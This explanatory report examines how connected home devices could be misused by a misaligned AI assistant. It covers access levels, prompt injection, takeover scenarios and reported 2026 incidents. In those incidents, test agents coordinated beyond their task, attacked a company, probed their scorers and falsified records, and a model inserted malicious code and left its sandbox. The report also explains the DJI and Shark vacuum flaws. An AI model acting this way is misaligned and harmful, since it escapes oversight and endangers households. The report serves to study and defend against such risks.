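# Phones, Smart Speakers and Home Robots as Sensors and Actuators for a Misaligned AI Assistant

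## Connected devices, assistants and misalignment

Many homes now contain machines that an AI assistant can operate over the internet. When someone says "warm the bedroom" to a smart speaker, the speaker sends the words to a data centre, where a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) interprets the request and identifies the bedroom's thermostat. Servers then send an instruction to that thermostat, which switches on the heating a few seconds after the person spoke. Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, counts thermostat control among the ordinary uses of AI home assistants.

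Almost every spoken request leaves something out, and the model's job in these products is largely to fill it in. In an example from Google's *Gemini for Home*, a person upstairs mentions being about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove. The person never names a room, but the lights come on in the kitchen downstairs.

Besides the household, the device and the model, there is the vendor, the company that runs a device's cloud service and issues its software. The vendor need not be the company that made the model. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ routes each request to whichever model suits it, choosing from models that include Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a product page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Apple also uses a rival's model. iPhone Life's *Apple Announces an LLM-Like Siri & Smarter Apple Intelligence* describes the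 system behind the new Siri as "Gemini-powered", and Gemini is Google's model. Google is both vendor and model maker for its own speakers. Leaks that O'Boyle (2026) relayed in *Sir Jony Ive's first OpenAI product to be an... Amazon Echo Dot?* describe a battery-powered OpenAI speaker with moving parts. If the leaks are right, OpenAI may also become both vendor and model maker.

A sensor is any part that measures something, such as a microphone, camera or thermometer. An actuator is any part through which software changes the world, such as a heater, motor, door lock or loudspeaker. A payment function is also an actuator because it takes money out of an account, even though nothing physically moves. One product often contains both sensors and actuators. Amazon (2026) sells a speaker whose camera can recognise a cereal box so that Alexa can help reorder it, and the same camera lets the owner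 view the room remotely. The company's newest small speaker, the Echo Dot, contains a hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats, so its actuators include hardware made by other firms.

Telemetry is the data that a device sends to its vendor about its state, use and surroundings. For the bedroom thermostat, that might include the temperature and when somebody changed it. The control plane is the group of servers that authenticate devices, send them commands and collect their telemetry. For Alexa, AWS lists among its parts a database, code that runs on demand, and a service that issues certificates to smart home devices so that the servers can recognise the devices.

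An over-the-air update is a change to a device's software that the vendor delivers through the network. Some updates fix faults. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers, and Nest camera* that Google began sending fixes for failed live streams to its first-generation Nest Cam cameras and original wired doorbell in November 2026. Other updates replace the assistant itself. Simons (2026) reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* that Google began replacing its older Assistant with Gemini on customers' existing Android phones in September 2026, and that the menu option for switching back disappeared.

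A device fleet is all the units of a connected product in customers' hands that one vendor can reach over the internet. Because the same control plane serves a great many homes, misbehavior there could affect far more people than a single misbehaving thermostat, which is a nuisance to one family.

### How many devices there are

The best-known figure for smart speakers comes from Amazon (2025), which, on a page updated in July 2026, puts the number of Alexa devices "out there today" at over 600 million. Gülen (2026), in *Amazon*, gives the same number as devices sold, citing a January 2026 interview with Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa. The technology magazine T3 describes it as Echo and Fire TV products shipped. The total therefore includes television sticks as well as speakers, and presumably many devices that are no longer used. It is an upper limit on the number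 of Alexa devices in use, and the number of working smart speakers among them must be lower.

Rausch also said that 97% of the devices Amazon ever shipped can run Alexa+, which would be about 580 million devices if all of them still worked. Amazon claimed in October 2026 that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using the new Alexa experiences. The number of speakers running Alexa+ can't be inferred from this figure, because it counts customers, who can also use Alexa+ through a phone app and a website.

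Phones are far more numerous. Google counted more than 3 billion active Android devices, including tablets, in May 2021, and Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices of all kinds in January 2026. These figures don't show how many owners use an assistant.

Yearly shipment figures for robots are easier to find than installed bases. The research firm IDC put worldwide shipments of robot vacuums at about 20 million in 2024. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that makers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, to buyers of all kinds. Companion robots are harder to count, because the label covers anything from a talking toy to a machine for an older person living alone. So the devices in wide use in 2026 can listen, talk, show things on screens, spend money and operate whatever the household has connected, but machines with arms and legs are still rare in homes.

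### What the assistants do unasked

Alexa+ is on general release in the United States and Canada and in early access in a growing number of other countries. The latest is Japan, where it arrived on 29 October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Alexa+ speaks without being asked. Amazon's examples are a suggestion to leave early because of heavy traffic and a notice that a gift has gone on sale. AWS adds an alert that the garage door is still unlocked after ten at night, and a morning routine that starts when Alexa recognises a particular person. AWS does not say whether the household has to set up that routine first, so it is unclear whether Alexa is following the household's rule or one it formed itself.

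In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks Alexa+ to get an oven repaired. Alexa+ searches the web, finds a repair firm through the booking service Thumbtack, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". The model makes every decision after the initial request, including which stranger comes to the house.

Google's equivalent is Gemini for Home. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* says that one opt-in covers every eligible device in the home, including any added later, and that everyone who lives there can use the features. It lists the voice assistant as early access in 20 countries. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that Gemini has replaced the old Assistant on Google's speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells. Because households still have to opt in, that report is better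 read as a description of Google's direction than of every home today.

The same Engadget article explains the main way Gemini acts without a new request. A user describes an event in plain language, such as a parcel arriving, and picks the cameras that should look for it. The automation runs when the model judges that the event has happened. Gemini also provides information unprompted. In *What's new*, a page for developers, Google describes a daily summary that Gemini draws from hours of sensor and video data and that identifies family members by name, and it promises partners "monetizable, proactive services". Tom's Guide's *I just found 7 hidden Google Home features powered by AI* describes suggested automations that are based on the household's habits and that users can decline.

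Since November 2026, Gemini can ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request, instead of guessing. But Keverenge reports that early-access tools from the same month let a customer's "personal agents" create and change household automations. One AI program can therefore write standing rules that another carries out.

According to Apple, its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, was released on 14 September 2026, is rolling out in English and was not initially available on iPhones in the EU. Apple (2026) describes an assistant that searches its owner's messages, emails and photos and takes actions across apps. In all of Apple's examples, the owner first asks for something. Viticci, in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, finds the underlying models "subpar" compared with the competition, but says Siri AI has an advantage that no competitor can match, because it is built into the phone, has information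 about the owner and can act in the apps the owner already uses. A vendor can thus give an assistant access to more data and apps without making its model more capable.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, offers an assistant called Doubao in China. In December 2025 it appeared as a technical preview on a ZTE phone, where it carries out the owner's instructions by reading the screen and tapping through other companies' apps.

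Apart from AWS's ambiguous morning routine, the physical actions in these descriptions start with a request or a rule from someone in the home. The models already have a good deal of discretion in how they respond, since they interpret vague requests, choose the steps of long tasks, or judge whether a camera image meets a condition. The vendors advertise plans to give them more.

### Four explanations for one warm bedroom

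A misaligned assistant is an AI assistant that pursues aims its users and maker did not intend, without an outside attacker directing it. It would choose actions because they served some end of its own, and would presumably keep doing so after a correction if it could. An assistant that mishears "bedroom" as "bathroom" has made a mistake, but that does not make it misaligned.

Suppose the bedroom heating comes on at three in the morning and nobody asked for it. The most likely explanation is a fault. Google recently fixed problems with confused voice commands, silent alarms and sleep timers that had never been set. If a fault is ruled out, four explanations remain, and they would look identical to someone in the room.

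A command to a connected device may come from a criminal who broke in with a stolen password or through a flaw in the vendor's software. The command then serves the criminal's purposes, and the assistant may have played no part in it.

Alternatively, an outsider may have tricked the assistant through prompt injection, which means planting text, sound or images that the assistant wrongly treats as instructions. Amazon encourages customers to forward emails from their children's school so that Alexa+ can add dates to a calendar, and Siri AI reads messages that other people wrote, so strangers' words reach these models every day. If the model obeys a command in those words, the outsider never has to log in, because the assistant carries out the command with its own valid access.

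The vendor, or a state with power over it, may be misusing access it already has. An employee might open a support tool out of curiosity or spite, or a government might compel the company to switch something on. Every login is genuine, so there is no break-in to detect.

Finally, the assistant may have acted on its own aims, sending the same command it uses to warm the bedroom on request, but for a reason that neither the household nor the maker intended. The number of homes it could affect depends on whether it can reach one customer's account, the vendor's whole service or the software on the devices.

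The line between misuse and misalignment is not always clear. If a company deliberately trained a hidden aim into its assistant, that would be misuse by the vendor, because the vendor intended it. The case would be harder to classify if someone secretly tampered with the training data and then walked away, because the aim came from an attacker but nobody is directing the assistant when it acts. For the people trying to stop the assistant, this looks much more like misalignment than like a break-in by an attacker.

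The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A new password may shut out a thief, but it won't stop a dishonest employee. Screening emails for planted commands helps against trickery, but not against a model that misbehaves without prompting. Investigators could often identify the cause from the vendor's records, which might show a login from an unfamiliar place, a suspicious message the model had just read, or activity from a staff account. A misaligned assistant might leave none of these traces. Investigators would then have to rule out the other explanations, which is slow and easy to get wrong because ordinary faults are so common.

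Most of the public evidence about harm through home devices comes from break-ins, demonstrations of prompt injection and insiders who abused their positions. This evidence is useful for establishing what the devices can be made to do. If an intruder unlocked a door through the control plane, then a command exists that unlocks the door, whoever sends it. But an assistant may not be able to do the same, because the intruder may have used a flaw that the assistant cannot exploit from where it runs. In other cases, an intruder may have worked for weeks to get the access that an assistant receives when a customer sets it up.

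Prompt injection comes closest to the misaligned case because the model, its tools and its permissions are the same in both, but the aim comes from the attacker. A successful attack shows that the assistant can take a harmful action without further approval, which is a reason for concern, but it does not show whether the assistant has harmful aims of its own.

Human attackers' motives do not transfer to AI systems either. Thieves want money, and governments that spy on homes usually want information about particular people. Their record does not show whether an AI system with unintended aims would have any use for a thermostat, or would prefer to leave household devices alone and avoid attention. Nobody has documented a misaligned assistant taking over a fleet of consumer devices, but this is limited reassurance because the newest assistants have not been in use for long. Amazon announced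 Alexa+ only in February 2025, and Gemini for Home entered early access that October. Only tests on models can show what an assistant would choose to do.

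## Why a misaligned assistant might use devices

A misaligned assistant might use devices as a means to some unrelated aim. For example, training might accidentally leave an assistant pursuing high customer ratings, whether or not it served its customers well. It would get better ratings if it could tell when people were in a good mood and ask them then, and better still if it could steer them toward generous answers. It would also have a reason to avoid being replaced, since it would then collect no more ratings. Many other unintended aims could lead to the same behavior, because information, influence and continued operation are useful for so many things. Agents with very different final aims may therefore seek the same means, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence.

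Homes already contain much of what a misaligned assistant would want. Their sensors collect information, and what a smart speaker says can influence the people who live there. Home devices would be least useful for keeping the assistant running. The models behind home assistants mostly run in data centres, so a speaker can't stop a vendor from switching one off. Devices could help only indirectly. For example, the assistant might use them to make itself so useful that customers would protest at losing it, or to learn from an owner's email that a replacement was coming.

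A problem with the assistant in one household could appear in many others, because every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set during training. All the copies therefore start with the same tendencies. Several products may also share one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with safeguards added to Fable so that the company can offer it to everyone. A hidden fault in the weights could affect the users of both.

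The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined how often different models try to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried, and more capable models did not cheat more. The institute thinks that how a developer trains a model greatly affects how often it tries to cheat. This supports the argument, since copies of a model share the same training.

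Copies of a misaligned model would not necessarily all misbehave at once, because what each copy does also depends on its instructions, its tools and the conversation it is in. If a model misused a device once in every million requests, a service handling 100 million requests a day would have about 100 incidents daily, scattered across unrelated homes. That would be a serious product fault, but it would be a campaign only if the copies acted toward the same end, either by communicating or by responding separately to the same trigger.

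### How people have imagined it

Participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering safety research, wrote a story set in 2026 about an assistant called Friendlyface. A company tests it thoroughly, finds nothing harmful and releases it. It gives advice, works with smart devices and always asks for confirmation before it acts. (In Amazon's example of Alexa+ arranging an oven repair, the assistant checks with the user less than Friendlyface does.) Customers love it. Over the next year it starts conversations more and more often, the company's directors begin to treat its suggestions as orders, and the company builds far more data centres than its services need. Eventually Friendlyface controls its opponents' access to their own devices and bank accounts.

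The story is meant as an example of how people could lose control, not as a prediction. It assumes, among other things, that no effective regulation exists. Household devices play a surprisingly small part in it. Friendlyface becomes powerful mostly because people choose to follow its advice, and its control over devices matters mainly at the end, when it uses them to shut out the few who resist.

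Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat people without being cleverer than them, because there could be so many AIs. He imagines a developer training an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money, recruit human allies and operate robots from a distance. Karnofsky expects that they would mostly behave until they saw a chance to win together.

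Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside why AIs would want to do this and asks only whether they could succeed. His numbers come from a forecast of computing costs, with human-level AI arriving around 2036, not from any existing system. The AIs in his account most need property where they can run servers without people shutting them down, and a fleet of smart speakers wouldn't give them that.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Most of the attackers it considers are people, from lone criminals to hostile states, who hijack robots with the help of AI. In the worst case, a coordinated attack on infrastructure, the attacker could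 be a hostile state or a misaligned AGI. The paper's example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which could disrupt a third of American container shipping.

The machines in that example are mostly vehicles and drones. Vermeer and colleagues say that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings. They are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and a computer powerful enough to run an advanced model on board. A model on such a robot could also keep running after the vendor had cut the connection, which it could not do on a speaker. These robots are still rare in homes. The usual home robot is a vacuum cleaner, and although an update can change how it uses its wheels and camera, it would need new hardware to handle objects as a robot with hands can.

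### Whether it would be worth the risk

These accounts leave open whether a misaligned assistant that could misuse household devices would have good reason to do so. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, has a framework that helps with this question. He developed it for AIs that try to take over the world, but notes that it also fits lesser forms of power-seeking, such as deceiving people or interfering with shutdown.

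Carlsmith's first requirements are that the AI can make plans and follow them consistently, and that it searches broadly enough to consider forbidden plans. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough for the plan to work. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee within five minutes has no use for a scheme that takes a week. Many household requests take seconds, and an assistant that cared about nothing beyond the current request would not meet the condition about time, but one that wanted high ratings indefinitely would.

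The remaining condition is that the AI's incentives favour misbehaving. For simplicity Carlsmith treats the AI as choosing by something like expected value, which makes it possible to write the condition as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that misusing devices succeeds, *S* the value of success to the assistant, *F* the value of failure, and *B* the value of the best option that involves no misuse. Misuse is worthwhile, from the assistant's point of view, when

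*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*.

*S* and *F* both include any reluctance the assistant has about the steps along the way, such as lying to a customer. With the baseline *B* set at zero, if success is worth 1 and failure is worth −10, the assistant needs a chance of success above about 91% for the attempt to be worthwhile. If success is worth 10 instead, it needs only a chance above 50%. These values are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but they show how much the required chance depends on how good success is and how bad failure is for the assistant.

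How much a misaligned assistant could gain from using devices depends on its access. With user-level access, meaning access to one customer's account and devices, it might learn one family's habits or influence what they buy. Service-level access, the ability to read from or command many customers' devices through the control plane, would multiply that gain. Update-level access, the ability to change the software that devices run, might be even more valuable, because altered software could remain in place after the vendor had replaced the assistant.

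The more ambitious a misaligned assistant's plan is, the less likely it probably is to succeed. An assistant that chooses a repair firm for a customer can deliberately choose a bad one without breaking into anything, and the customer may never suspect. But if an assistant unlocked a hundred thousand doors in one night, the vendor's telemetry would show it and customers would call within minutes.

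A vendor that caught the assistant could retrain or withdraw it. How much the assistant would mind depends partly on how long it could otherwise expect to keep running. Vendors replace models quickly: AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.2 by 9 November. A model with a few months left has less to lose by being caught but less time to carry out a slow plan, unless it expects a successor that shares its aims to continue the plan.

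*B* also matters, though people tend to forget it. People with clashing values mostly live together without violence, partly because trade and cooperation get them much of what they want. An assistant that could achieve most of its unintended aim through honest service would have little reason to gamble. The assistant that wants high ratings may be in this position, since good service also earns high ratings.

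These considerations suggest that small, deniable misuse of an assistant's existing permissions would be more tempting to it than anything spectacular, though this inference assumes that the assistant weighs its prospects at all. Carlsmith's own conclusion is that older arguments about AI takeover lean heavily on the assumption that an AI could win easily and by many different routes. Closing one route achieves little against an AI that powerful. A weaker AI with only a few routes is easier to hold back, because training it not to deceive people, or denying it one permission, may remove its best option. Nothing publicly known about today's home assistants suggests that they have many routes to large-scale power.

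### Weak gadgets and better targets

Consumer devices are arguably poor tools for a power-seeking AI. Most are weak, and they vary between makers, so a trick that works on one lock may fail on another. Their owners are also often nearby, and are likely to complain if, for example, a heater comes on at three in the morning.

The variety of devices gives less protection than it seems to, because smart home platforms let one assistant operate many makers' products with the same few commands, and a misaligned assistant could use those commands too. Visibility makes physical misuse harder but hardly hinders listening, since a microphone serving an unintended purpose looks just like one waiting for a request. Ordinary faults are also common enough that people could mistake misuse for a malfunction. The weakness of individual devices is harder to dismiss. The best reply is that many devices together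 can have a significant effect, as with electrical demand, but that requires service-level access and close coordination.

A more damaging objection is that data centres and company systems are better targets, because they hold the computing power, the money and the model's own weights. An AI that wanted to survive or grow would get more from one poorly guarded server than from a large number of smart speakers, and Karnofsky's scenario supports this view. One reply is that an assistant already has permission to be in the home, whereas it would have to break into a data centre. Another is that the people who run data centres have phones and families, so a home assistant might learn something useful about them. Both replies are reasonable, but they make household devices a supplement to the main target. An assistant with grand aims would probably seek power elsewhere and use devices to gather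 information and influence people.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could pay, persuade or threaten people into acting for them, in answer to those who find it reassuring that humans own the buildings, control the electricity and can pull the plug. Experiments have found that chatbots can change people's opinions and increase donations. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

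For today's fleets, though, the reassurance has considerable merit. A misaligned assistant would reach devices through central servers, so the vendor could stop the model there without having to unplug speakers in each home. This works only if the vendor notices in time and still controls those servers.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provided some evidence of how real models behave. In both, models went well beyond their assigned task during cybersecurity tests, without an outside attacker directing them.

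The larger incident involved tens of thousands of AI agents that OpenAI had launched to test their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

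The agents were trying to pass the test. Some of its tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to understand how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

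This is close to what the first step of the argument predicts. The ordinary aim of getting a passing score led agents to seek information about their evaluators and influence over the evidence those evaluators would see. It is also the best example so far of the coordination that Karnofsky imagines. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that could have spoiled their own chances so that the group could learn something. But a simpler explanation than a desire for power is that the agents were trying extremely hard to finish a task. Also, most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the message board, although many may never have come across it.

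The findings are limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, missed a small fraction of the activity, and relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read the enormous volume of records. The incident is also poor evidence about homes, because the agents had a test that rewarded breaking into software and they chose to target a company's computer system. If anything, that choice supports the sceptics who say an AI would go after company systems first.

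In the other test, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

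Nine runs in 43 is about one in five. All 43 used the same model, so the result also shows that copies with shared tendencies can behave differently from run to run.

At first it was unclear whether the model knew that the people were real, and AISI's early account called the picture "mixed". The institute's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were especially prominent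 in Mythos 5.

The mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and what it did would be worrying in a home assistant. A vendor could not rely on asking the assistant whether an action would hurt a customer, because it might answer correctly and still take the action. How often this would happen in a home is unknown. Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking challenge without its usual safeguards, while a consumer product would normally have safeguards and narrower tools.

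Later models did better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, in 3.3%. Such a large drop within months suggests that developers can change this behavior, which fits AISI's view that training shapes it. It also means that the July results are already a poor guide to Anthropic's newest models.

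However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If some of its restraint depends on that suspicion, the 3.1% figure may be too low for situations where it doesn't suspect a test. The figure also can't be applied to a fleet of consumer devices, because it concerns files and credentials on a computer. Researchers have begun to test models that control physical machines, including one in charge of a robot dog that people tried to shut down, but a laboratory robot is very different from millions of devices in customers' homes.

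## How a command reaches a device

When a user tells an assistant to "warm the bedroom", the command usually passes through the computers of the company that runs the assistant, then those of the company that made the thermostat, before it reaches the thermostat. Amazon describes the steps for Alexa in its documentation for device makers, and Google's system works in much the same way.

When setting up the thermostat, the customer links their Amazon account to their account with the thermostat's maker. The maker's service issues an access token, a string of characters that gives Alexa access to that customer's devices. The maker's software then sends Alexa a list of those devices and the operations each one supports. This list limits the assistant because it determines which commands exist. If the maker lists only temperature settings, Alexa has no command for changing the thermostat's software.

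### From speech to a tool call

Alexa used to interpret requests by fixed rules. Amazon's Daniel Rausch told the automation trade association A3 (2026) that Alexa now draws on more than 70 models.

Whichever model handles the request, it answers with a tool call, a structured instruction that other software can carry out. Here the call would specify the bedroom thermostat, the operation and the new temperature. Amazon says the models behind Alexa+ can chain several calls, so one sentence from a customer may lead to several actions.

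Alexa then sends the thermostat's maker a message containing the command, the device's identifier and information that authenticates the customer. This information identifies an account but doesn't prove who spoke, so a guest can usually turn up the bedroom heat too.

Riskier commands can require another check. Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes two, a spoken yes or no and a PIN, and recommends the PIN for security devices. A spoken "yes" would be weak protection against a misaligned assistant that also relayed the user's answer, because the assistant could report a "yes" that nobody said. A PIN would be better, at least until the assistant had heard a customer say it.

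### From the maker's cloud to the heater

Google's assistant attaches the user's access token to every command, according to Google's *Intents*. The maker's servers check this token before acting on the command. They should check both who is asking, by confirming that the token is genuine (authentication), and what that person may do, by confirming that the thermostat belongs to them (authorisation). Some servers may authenticate the user correctly but omit the authorisation check.

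The command then goes to a message broker, a server that delivers messages between a maker's devices and its other computers. The thermostat keeps an open connection to the broker. A well-configured broker checks the thermostat's certificate when the thermostat connects, and checks which messages it may send and receive.

The thermostat itself may do very little to check a command. Tuya, which supplies a cloud platform to device makers, says a device does not need to identify Alexa as the source of a command. The thermostat can therefore respond to a command from a misaligned assistant exactly as it would to one from the customer's phone app.

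Finally, the maker's software reports to Alexa whether the command succeeded, and Alexa tells the customer. If someone later turns the heating down by hand, the maker's cloud can report that too. A misaligned assistant could lie in its spoken reply, but the maker might still have a record of the command, and the customer could check the thermostat.

In some arrangements, the device maker is less involved. Matter, a shared standard for smart home devices, lets Alexa control a device locally, without sending the command through the maker's cloud. Amazon also offers to manage a maker's cloud for it. In either case, Amazon may be the only company with a full record of what the assistant did.

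Apart from the spoken confirmation or PIN, these checks all concern identity and permission. A command the household never wanted will pass them if it carries the household's token.

### Three levels of access

The levels of access differ in which part of this path someone controls.

| Level | What it covers | Who normally has it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level | One customer's account and devices | The customer and any assistant the customer has linked | Warming one family's bedroom |
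| Service-level | Many customers' devices | The vendor's servers and some of its staff | Warming every bedroom that has this brand of thermostat |
| Update-level | The devices' software | The vendor's systems for releasing updates | Changing how the thermostats respond to all later commands |

An assistant serving one household normally has only user-level access, which is the main limit on what it could do. According to Google's *Account Linking*, each user has to link an account before Google's assistant can receive their list of devices. In a sensible design, the software around the model attaches the token for the account in use, and the model cannot affect which token is sent. If the model named a stranger's thermostat, the command would still carry the household user's token, and the maker's servers should refuse it.

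Many copies of one model could still misuse devices in the same way, each in its own household, with only user-level access. Each command would look proper by itself, so the vendor would have to notice the pattern across homes to detect the misuse. But without a way to communicate, the copies couldn't divide up work or learn from one another's failures.

An assistant would need service-level or update-level access to direct a whole fleet. The vendor might grant it, for example by asking an AI agent to diagnose faults across all its thermostats. Otherwise the assistant would need to find a flaw in the control plane. Researchers found such flaws at two robot vacuum makers in 2026.

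### The DJI Romo

The first was at DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, which also makes a robot vacuum called the Romo. The Romo communicates with DJI's servers through MQTT, a messaging system common in connected devices.

A device using MQTT publishes each message to a topic, and the broker forwards the message to everyone subscribed to that topic. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that publishes to "floor1/room1/temp". Someone who wants the temperature of every room on that floor can subscribe to "floor1/+/temp", because the plus sign stands for any single level of the topic. A hash sign at the end stands for any number of levels, so subscribing to a hash sign alone can cover every device on the broker.

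These wildcards help a vendor monitor thousands of devices, but letting customers use them is dangerous unless the broker restricts each customer to their own topics. DJI's broker had no such restriction, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. He then extracted the token for his own robot and connected with an app he had built. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

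Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reprints The Verge's report on a demonstration on 10 February. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 robots and collected more than 100,000 messages. The robots reported every three seconds, giving details such as their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. The total was more than 10,000 devices including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

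The reporter wondered whether the AI tool had made the robots up, so he got the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing. With only that number, Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. The floor plan reached a laptop in another country even though DroneXL had described the Romo as "privacy by design" at its European launch because it stored room maps on the robot.

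The evidence about cameras and remote control is weaker. Azdoufal said he could steer the robots and see and hear through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had restricted that access, and he could not drive the colleague's robot or use its camera or microphone. He did open his own robot's video feed without entering its security PIN. DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video, which partly supports his account.

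DJI said its own staff had found the problem in late January. It released a patch on 8 February that did not reach all its servers, and a second on 10 February that covered the rest. The company told The Verge that the issue was resolved, but about half an hour later the reporter watched thousands of robots appear on Azdoufal's map. By the next morning Azdoufal could not reach any robots, including his own.

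DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that two independent researchers reported the flaw after its own review, and that it found no evidence of misuse. It told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, but that there might be a handful of exceptions. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw first.

DJI also stressed, correctly, that the robots' communications had always been encrypted with TLS, the standard that protects most web traffic. The encryption was irrelevant because TLS protects messages on their way to and from the broker, and the broker was delivering readable messages to anyone with a valid login who subscribed to them.

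Azdoufal had found other flaws, and DroneXL reported on 17 February that at least one was still unfixed. In September DJI launched a second Romo range, which Campbell (2026) covered for Engadget in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*.

In the Romo case, a single customer's token was enough for service-level access, and an AI tool did some of the technical work, although a person chose the goal. A voice assistant limited to the commands that DJI had listed could not have done what Azdoufal did, because he wrote his own program to communicate with the broker. An AI agent that could run code and had a customer's DJI login would have been much better placed to find the flaw.

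### The Shark vacuums

A flaw in SharkNinja's robot vacuums gave clearer evidence of control. A researcher who goes by tokay0 took one apart and extracted the certificate that identified it to SharkNinja's cloud service on AWS. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the service to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. SharkNinja's access rules were so broad that someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to the inboxes of others.

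According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the commands ran with root privileges, which give full control of the vacuum's operating system. They could expose the camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. The researcher tried them only on vacuums he had bought, and got live video from one.

He also watched one AWS region, a geographic area in which Amazon groups its data centres, for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816 responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. That is about 100 times the number of Romos in Azdoufal's demonstration. The flaw might have reached that many devices, but he did not take them over, so the count does not show how many attacks would have succeeded. A certificate from one region did not work in another.

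Someone with root access can run any command on a machine, and can often also change its software. This blurs the difference between service-level and update-level access. Checks on official updates may not prevent these changes, because the commands arrive by a different route.

The researcher needed physical access to one vacuum to get the certificate. An assistant in a data centre could not do this itself, though one with enough access to a vacuum's computer might be able to read the certificate there. The researcher says he reported the flaw on 1 March. SharkNinja patched it on 20 July, a week after he published his method, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026).

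### Attacks from nearby

The G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $20,000. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described a way to take full control of any G1 within Bluetooth range. The robot accepted some Bluetooth messages from devices that had never paired with it (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

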